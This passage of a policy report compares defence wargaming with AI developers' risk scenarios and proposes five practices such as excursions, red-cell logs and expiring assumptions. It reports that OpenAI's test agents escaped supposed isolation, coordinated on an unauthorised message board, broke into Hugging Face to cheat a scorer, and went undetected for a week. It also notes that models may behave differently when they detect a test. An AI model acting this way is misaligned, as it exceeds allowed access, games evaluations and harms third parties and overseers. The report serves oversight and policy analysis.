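| Designers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.15 |
| Experts' and forecasters' estimate | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.25 |
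| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

Both forecasts were much too high for both groups. Based on the designers' figures, about 31 people with models would have succeeded, but only four did. The trial did not refute the forecast ratios of 2.15 and 2.25, however, because both lie within the range of uncertainty. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

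Even if the ratio was right, the overall rates matter for a risk estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups attempt an attack and that their chances match those in the trial. If 12 per cent succeed unaided and a model multiplies that by 2.25, the model adds 1.5 successful attacks. If only 6.6 per cent succeed unaided, the same multiplier adds about 0.8. A developer that measured its model's help correctly but relied on the experts' guess of 12 per cent for novices would therefore overstate the added risk by about 80 per cent.

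Between the second week and the eighth, participants without language models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those who had one came to think it had helped them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A company that asked novices how much its model might help would therefore get different answers depending on whether they had tried using it in the lab.

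In Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4, people had scored 2.5 times as high with the model as without it, which seemed to show a larger effect. But they were writing plans for obtaining a weapon, and a language model can probably help more with planning than with keeping cells alive in a laboratory.

Unlike the trial's participants, real attackers would have to find their own equipment and materials and combine the steps into one project. But they could study at home, work together and keep trying for longer than eight weeks. The trial provides little evidence about the well-funded team in Anthropic's scenario for new weapons, whose members might already know how to do the laboratory work.

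The models used also limit what the trial shows. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, without the filters that block dangerous answers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and participants got access to them with less than half of it left. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the best models could do. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology questions in mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. A developer releasing a model in late 2026 would need a new trial before relying on the same conclusion.

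### Tests that were not isolated

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on isolated virtual computers to contain them. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they did this mainly to cheat by finding solutions to the test.

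OpenAI's staff wrongly assumed that the agents could not reach outside systems and that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. In a summary of an outside investigation, Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board from 7 to 13 July. They found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

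The difficulty of the test made matters worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Many also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

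OpenAI had chances to notice that its assumptions were failing. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They treated the outage as a security problem, blocked a known route, had the affected service rebuilt and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

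According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, the day the company finished rebuilding the service, so the belief that the repair had restored isolation was out of date within a day. Defence planners' assumptions about an enemy's ships usually hold for years, because ships take years to build, but an assumption about what a model cannot do may hold only until somebody trains a better model or gives the existing one more time.

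Outsiders have more evidence about this incident than about most wargames, but much of it comes from OpenAI. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the early signs in May and most of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own research network. The investigators could examine how the agents behaved during the attack, but the public relies largely on OpenAI to explain why its staff had not stopped the agents sooner.

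On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models, like OpenAI's, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had relied on the same kind of assumption, which makes it harder to blame the failure on one careless team.

### Had anyone foreseen it?

Parts of the incident were already familiar. Researchers had known for about a decade that AI systems sometimes earn a reward in ways their designers did not intend. OpenAI illustrates this with an old boat-racing program that circled to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. Loss of human control was already one of the Code's four compulsory risks, and RAND had built an exercise around uncontrolled AI agents. OpenAI had also taken part in METR's pilot assessment of agents inside AI companies.

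Among the developers' published documents, Anthropic's sabotage scenario comes closest to the OpenAI incident, but it concerns a model with wide access inside a company. The agents at OpenAI were not supposed to have wide access, and they attacked an outside company to do well in a test. None of these scenarios, as published, describes hundreds of agents in supposedly separate tests working together for that purpose.

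One of the three investigators later described her surprise at the attack in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She studies such risks for a living, so her surprise is some evidence that the details were hard to foresee. Someone may still have foreseen them, because developers keep many of their scenarios private and somebody at OpenAI may have written one that fitted.

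Without foreseeing the whole chain of events, OpenAI could still have asked what would happen if a test was not isolated, much as the Army asked in 1990 what would happen if troops set out only after the war had begun. The answer would have depended on what the agents could reach from inside the test and how soon staff would notice. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, more than a week after the agents had returned to the internet. The company connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day, after Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

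METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents more fully. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the researchers would establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. It would take longer if the developer had not recorded why it believed a test was isolated, because the investigators would have to reconstruct its reasoning from the test's design and its builders' memories.

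## Which defence practices carry over to AI developers' scenarios

No rule in the Code specifically requires a company to ask what would happen if an assumption like OpenAI's were wrong. Defence ministries have tried several ways of making sure that someone asks, and five of them would fit into the Code fairly easily. The case for these five rests mostly on the well-documented failures they were meant to remedy, because there is much less evidence about what happened after ministries adopted them.

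### A starting point from outside the company

The armed services reportedly got their favoured programmes written into the Pentagon's common scenarios. Requiring AI developers to use a scenario written by someone else would guard against the same problem.

Suppose the AI Office publishes a scenario in which five criminals attack the regional electricity company for ransom. They have €50,000, six months and nobody inside the company. Each developer then works out how much its own model would help them.

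The Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) already requires developers to take account of relevant information from the AI Office and its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, both when they list their risks and when they model them. A published scenario would therefore enter the assessment at two points. But a company can take account of a scenario and still decide not to use it, so making every developer use it would probably require a revised Code. Guidance would be quicker, and in a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the Code's chairs asked the AI Office to keep issuing it.

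The Commission is already paying for something similar. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) describes a €9 million tender, split into six lots, for technical help with assessing systemic risks. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office over three years to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. The announcement does not say that developers will have to use them.

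A regulator may know too little to write a good scenario, and there are few experts it can hire to help. SecureBio, for example, belongs to the consortium and has also advised Anthropic on biological threats. That need not bias its work, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that society needs risk assessments from people without commercial or contractual ties to developers. Applying that standard strictly in biosecurity might exclude many of the best-informed people.

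Dividing scenarios into two tiers, as the Pentagon used to, could reduce the problem. Outsiders could write the first tier, which covers the attackers, their aims and the assumptions. The developer would write the second, on what its model adds and how its safeguards respond. This would prevent the developer from choosing a weak attacker, without requiring outsiders to know the model's secrets. GAO wanted the Pentagon's starting points to be detailed enough to share but flexible enough for users to vary. A two-page description of a criminal group would probably meet that standard better than a full Detailed View.

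Defence offers little proof that having outsiders write the scenarios works, because the services always helped to draft the Pentagon's. NATO comes closer to using outsiders, since a common headquarters calculates what each member should provide. Its members have accepted this arrangement for years, but that does not show that it gives them better forces.

### Excursions that the developer has to run

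Scenario writers have to assume values for things nobody knows. The military services did not test some of their most important assumptions, such as how ready their units would be. The Pentagon's 2022 standards now require any analysis that supports a decision to include excursions, which are variations of the scenario with different assumptions.

An attack might take five steps, all of which must succeed, where success at one step does not change the chances at the next. If the attackers have a 50 per cent chance at each step, their overall chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, and if they have an 80 per cent chance, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

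| Chance at each step | Chance of the whole attack | Expected successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.3 |
| 60% | 8% | 0.8 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 33% | 3.3 |

Varying one assumption about the attackers' skill changes the result tenfold. A developer could report only the first row and call the risk low, and a panel of experts might find nothing obviously wrong with 50 per cent.

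The analyst has to vary the steps together, as with the short warning and the damaged port in the invented war, because a better hacker is likely to do better at most of them. Raising the chance of success at one step from 50 to 80 per cent and leaving the other four at 50 per cent gives an overall chance of only 5 per cent, which is probably too low.

Averaging across attackers can also understate the risk. Suppose half the groups that might attack have a 50 per cent chance of success at each of five steps, and the other half have an 80 per cent chance. Using the average of 65 per cent for each step gives an overall chance of 12 per cent. Calculating the overall chance for each kind of group and then averaging gives 18 per cent, because the skilled groups account for nearly all the successes.

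The Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires the Model Report to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which the developer's case for accepting a risk would no longer hold. An excursion can help find those conditions. If the developer accepts an overall chance of attack success of up to 10 per cent, its case fails once the attackers' chance of success at each step exceeds about 63 per cent. The developer could put that figure in the report, and an outside evaluator could then test whether a skilled group using the model exceeds it.

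A company that chose its own excursions could still pick harmless ones, so the AI Office should name some that everyone must run. An obvious one would vary the attacker's skill. Another would assume that someone has stolen a vetted customer's account. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (Sudarshan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) finds that evaluations have mostly covered ordinary release, and that programmes giving trusted users fuller access have received less consistent attention. Developers could also assume that their automatic shutdown fails. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of AI news, an automatic shutdown failed on 20 September 2026, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

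This practice has the best evidence of the five. The Air Force's F-35 study and the CSIS games both show that excursions can reveal something useful to people willing to look, but neither shows that anyone bought different weapons afterwards.

Giving the chance at each step as a range shows how uncertain the estimate is, whereas a single figure can make a guess look scientific. Experts can also give a range more easily. They may be unable to say whether a group's chance is 55 or 60 per cent but be quite sure that it is below 80. If they cannot say whether it is above or below 63 per cent, the developer does not know whether the risk is acceptable by its own standard, and the safety margin in Measure 4.1 should reflect that uncertainty.

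### A red cell with a record of who overruled it

Excursions change the values in a scenario, but they rarely add a route that its writers did not think of. A red cell might find one, but the people running the exercise can overrule the cell, as the controllers did in Millennium Challenge 2002. Outsiders know those controllers' reasons only because the Red commander wrote them down.

An AI developer could bring in the red cell between drafting its scenarios and modelling them. The cell would see the drafts and a description of the safeguards, and could attack by any route open to a real opponent. Management could overrule the cell, but each time a log would record the objection, the decision, the reason for it and who made it.

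Suppose a red cell at Anthropic had suggested that an attacker might get a job as a contractor, and a manager had replied that the outside firms screened their staff. Recording this exchange would have taken two lines, and anyone who read it later could have called the firms to check the manager's claim.

Samwald and colleagues require the Model Report to describe how the developer decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision, so the log would be useful immediately. Inside the company, the red cell would probably belong with "risk assurance", one of four responsibilities that signatories must assign under Commitment 8. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the other three as oversight, ownership, and support and monitoring. The developer must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff,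 money, computing power and access to information.

An outside team would be more independent. The AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access much like an employee's for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about how to resolve disputes over the scope of an assessment, when a developer may redact the findings, and whether individual evaluators should rotate. A red cell needs answers to the same questions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system the AI Office is developing to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In July 2026, the office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, who were broadly positive but had some concerns.

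The Code already protects outside evaluators who study a model after its release and follow certain rules. The developer may not retaliate against them for what they publish and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Red cell members who read draft scenarios would need similar protection against retaliation, with stricter rules on publishing anything about weapons.

The defence evidence comes mostly from a few famous games, which may not be typical. They show that an opponent who is free to choose their own moves can find serious weaknesses, and the Vietnam games show that leaders may go ahead anyway. We can only guess whether a log would have changed their minds.

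A company's lawyers would probably object to the log, because a list of rejected warnings would help anyone who later sued. Staff might start raising their doubts informally, without a record. The Code requires the AI Office to follow the Act's confidentiality rules for what it receives, but that would not necessarily keep the log out of court. The company could limit the harm by recording decisions but not the discussion behind them. Some loss of frankness seems acceptable, since an unrecorded warning is easy to forget and impossible for a later investigator to find.

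### Someone who compares the companies

At the time of GAO's audit, nobody in the Pentagon could say whether a larger Navy or a larger Air Force would do more to win a particular war. The AI Office faces a similar difficulty in comparing developers' cyber risk estimates, because one developer may express its risk as a single word and another as a range of percentages.

Results reported in the same format can still be hard to compare. Suppose two companies use the scenario about the electricity company, and one reports a 3 per cent chance that the criminals succeed while the other reports 33 per cent. The second company's model may be far more dangerous, or the company may have assumed more skilful criminals. The AI Office could find out by asking each company to rerun its analysis with the other's assumptions. If the two companies get about the same answer when they use the same assumptions,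 their models are probably similar and the original difference came from what they assumed about the criminals.

The AI Office is the obvious body to do this, because it receives the Model Reports and unredacted safety frameworks of all the signatories concerned. The number of companies should be manageable, since the Code's chairs drafted the Safety and Security Chapter on the assumption that only about five to 15 developers would have systemic risk obligations, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*.

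Several outside groups have already found comparison difficult. GovAI attributes the difficulty in biology to different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps an attacker. Some of GovAI's nine recommendations would need new guidance or a revised Code. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also acknowledges in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that companies' threat models and thresholds vary.

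Outsiders can compare companies' public promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks on many points, including whether a third party has validated the company's risk models. One developer scored zero on that point because it had said only that it might involve outsiders "where appropriate". Graders who see only published frameworks cannot tell whether a company's private practice exceeds or falls short of its promises.

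There is little evidence from defence to support having a body that makes comparisons. When GAO closed its recommendation on the subject, it cited no case in which a comparison by the Pentagon's Analysis Working Group had changed a decision.

Comparison could also make matters worse, because companies that learn where they stand might all move towards the mildest scenario the AI Office has let pass and then defend it as best practice. The AI Office could reduce this risk by questioning any company whose assumptions are much milder than the rest and by not publishing a ranking. It would still need its own view of the attackers to judge whether the majority was right.

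### Scenarios that expire

When the Pentagon's scenarios went out of date, the services kept using them, and each service updated parts on its own. AI models change much faster than armies, so the same habit would do more damage in an AI company.

In the Code, Samwald and colleagues require developers to reassess their whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss involving their own or a similar model suggests that a risk is unacceptable. METR's example framework also requires the developer to repeat the full risk assessment of its most capable models at least every six months. The developer may skip a model's reassessment if the model has not changed, if the developer will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

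A developer need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that it judges "still appropriate". An old scenario can therefore remain in use through several reviews because nobody has a reason to reopen it. With an expiry date, the scenario would lapse unless a named person renewed it and explained why.

A scenario's assumptions should expire at different times. A description of a criminal group's size and budget might last two years. The assumption that the model cannot find a certain kind of software flaw should expire when the developer trains a more capable model. The assumption that a test environment is isolated should expire whenever somebody changes the system that isolates it.

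Developers already have some of the information they need to set these dates, because under Measure 1.1 they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. If a company expects such a model in nine months, a scenario that depends on the tier being out of reach should expire well before then. Measure 1.3 also requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework has changed. A similar changelog for scenarios would help outsiders judge changes such as Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 tier.

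Letting a scenario expire without a replacement can be as bad as keeping an outdated one. The Pentagon's Joint Staff, for example, retired its concepts of operations in 2018 and left the services to revise the old ones themselves. There is no good evidence from defence that fixed dates prevent either problem.

Renewal might also become a formality, with someone approving dozens of scenarios at once without reviewing them properly. It might be better to keep expired scenarios available for reference but not let a developer rely on them when releasing a more capable model. The launch team would then have a reason to renew them, but also a reason to rush, so someone outside the team should approve the result.

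### Where AI differs from defence

An armed service has reason to make the enemy in its scenarios strong, because a serious threat justifies its programmes. AI developers usually have the opposite incentive, since they gain from a finding of acceptable risk. A defence auditor can therefore go through the list of forces in a scenario and ask who added each one, while a reviewer of AI scenarios has to look for attackers and routes that are missing.

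However, the incentives are similar in that a military service prefers war scenarios its own weapons can win, and an AI developer may prefer attack scenarios its own safeguards can stop. A developer that wants to impress investors can even describe a frighteningly powerful model and an excellent filter in the same document, much as a service describes a formidable enemy and the aircraft that will defeat it.

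An armed service asks for better defences when an enemy buys more missiles, but an AI developer may argue that its own safeguards make little difference once a competitor has released an unsafe model. Safety frameworks can include clauses that allow for this. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. A shared scenario would need a rule on whether developers may assume that attackers already have someone else's model.

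In some AI developers' scenarios, the opponent is the model itself. Officers who play a foreign admiral can draw on what they know of his training and past battles, and on their own ambitions and fears. Nobody has comparable experience of hundreds of AI agents working together. But a developer can run the same scenario a thousand times with the actual model, which a defence ministry can't do with an enemy admiral. The results are useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and it may not if it detects that it is being tested.

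The assumption that attacks are independent also fails for copies of a model. If ten unrelated groups each have a 3 per cent chance of success, they will practically never all succeed. Ten copies of one model share the same abilities and blind spots, so in the extreme case they all succeed or all fail, and the chance of ten successes is 3 per cent. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases, but the copies are far more likely to cause a large-scale disaster. A red cell for this kind of risk should therefore include people who study model behaviour and people who run the company's computer systems, and it would need to know where the company uses its models. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a common standard for reports on internal use, designed to satisfy three sets of regulations.

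Finally, developers who are given a scenario in advance can prepare for that scenario alone. A company that expects questions about an electricity supplier could train its model to refuse them, but not to refuse the same questions about a water supplier. Schools deal with this problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret. The AI Office could likewise publish the attackers' skills and budget but keep the target and the test tasks secret.

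A shared scenario may also lead every company to make the same mistake, much as American planners long assumed they could use airfields close to the enemy. Developers should therefore keep writing their own scenarios alongside the shared one, as Measure 2.2 requires.

### Who supports shared scenarios and who objects

The AI Office has given shared scenarios their most practical support by paying for some. Its Scientific Panel has not got as far. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that in November 2026 the panel, appointed in June, was still deciding the scope of its first projects on cyber risk, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It had already contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's incidents. The Office asked what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments,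 which is close to asking which of their scenarios had been wrong.

The LessWrong post *a call for better risk modelling* describes how outsiders could influence developers without waiting for the AI Office. Signatories promise to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, so a researcher who publishes a better model of a risk could, in theory, change what companies have to use. Many important risks still have no standard model, and the field lags far behind nuclear engineering and aviation. But the promise covers methods, so a company could adopt a researcher's way of calculating risk and still reject the researcher's description of the attacker.

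In *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) wants evaluations specified clearly enough that a regulator in one country can interpret results from another. He addresses his recommendations to the AI Office, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and the international network of AI safety institutes. A standards body would be slower than the AI Office but could give a scenario more authority outside Europe.

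The Frontier Model Forum could bring the AI companies' experts together more easily than anyone else. But its members would then be writing the scenarios used to test them, as the US military services have done since 2019.

Other researchers would have the developer do the writing and outsiders review it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how this works in industries such as nuclear power. The developer writes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. An independent party reviews the argument, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision. This suits risks inside the company, where the developer knows the most. It is less suitable for risks from outside attackers, because a reviewer who starts from the developer's account may never consider an attacker who applies for a job as a contractor.

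*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems on which experts lack a consensus from those where they agree on what to do but companies have not done it. This distinction can help decide which defence practices to introduce first. Companies could add expiry dates and excursions to their scenarios next month. A common scenario for loss of control would have to wait until experts agree on more of the facts, or be written in several competing versions.

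The clearest opposition has been to cooperation among the companies in general. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they might look like "moat digging". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already have strong reasons of their own to move at a safe pace. Elon Musk suggested instead that competitors test one another's models before release. Rivals would search hard for faults, but they might also exaggerate them or learn things they could use.

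Ferguson's worry applies less if a public body writes the scenario, because the companies then do not need to negotiate with one another. Part of it remains, because a demanding scenario is a greater burden for a small newcomer, relative to its size, than for OpenAI. However, the Code lets small firms report in less detail, and a ready-made scenario might even save them work.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than opposition. The FAR.AI consortium's three years run until about early 2029, while developers release new models every few months. Central Command's rough plan for Iraq was useful because it was ready in time. The consortium could likewise give developers a short description of one attacker now and add the thresholds later.
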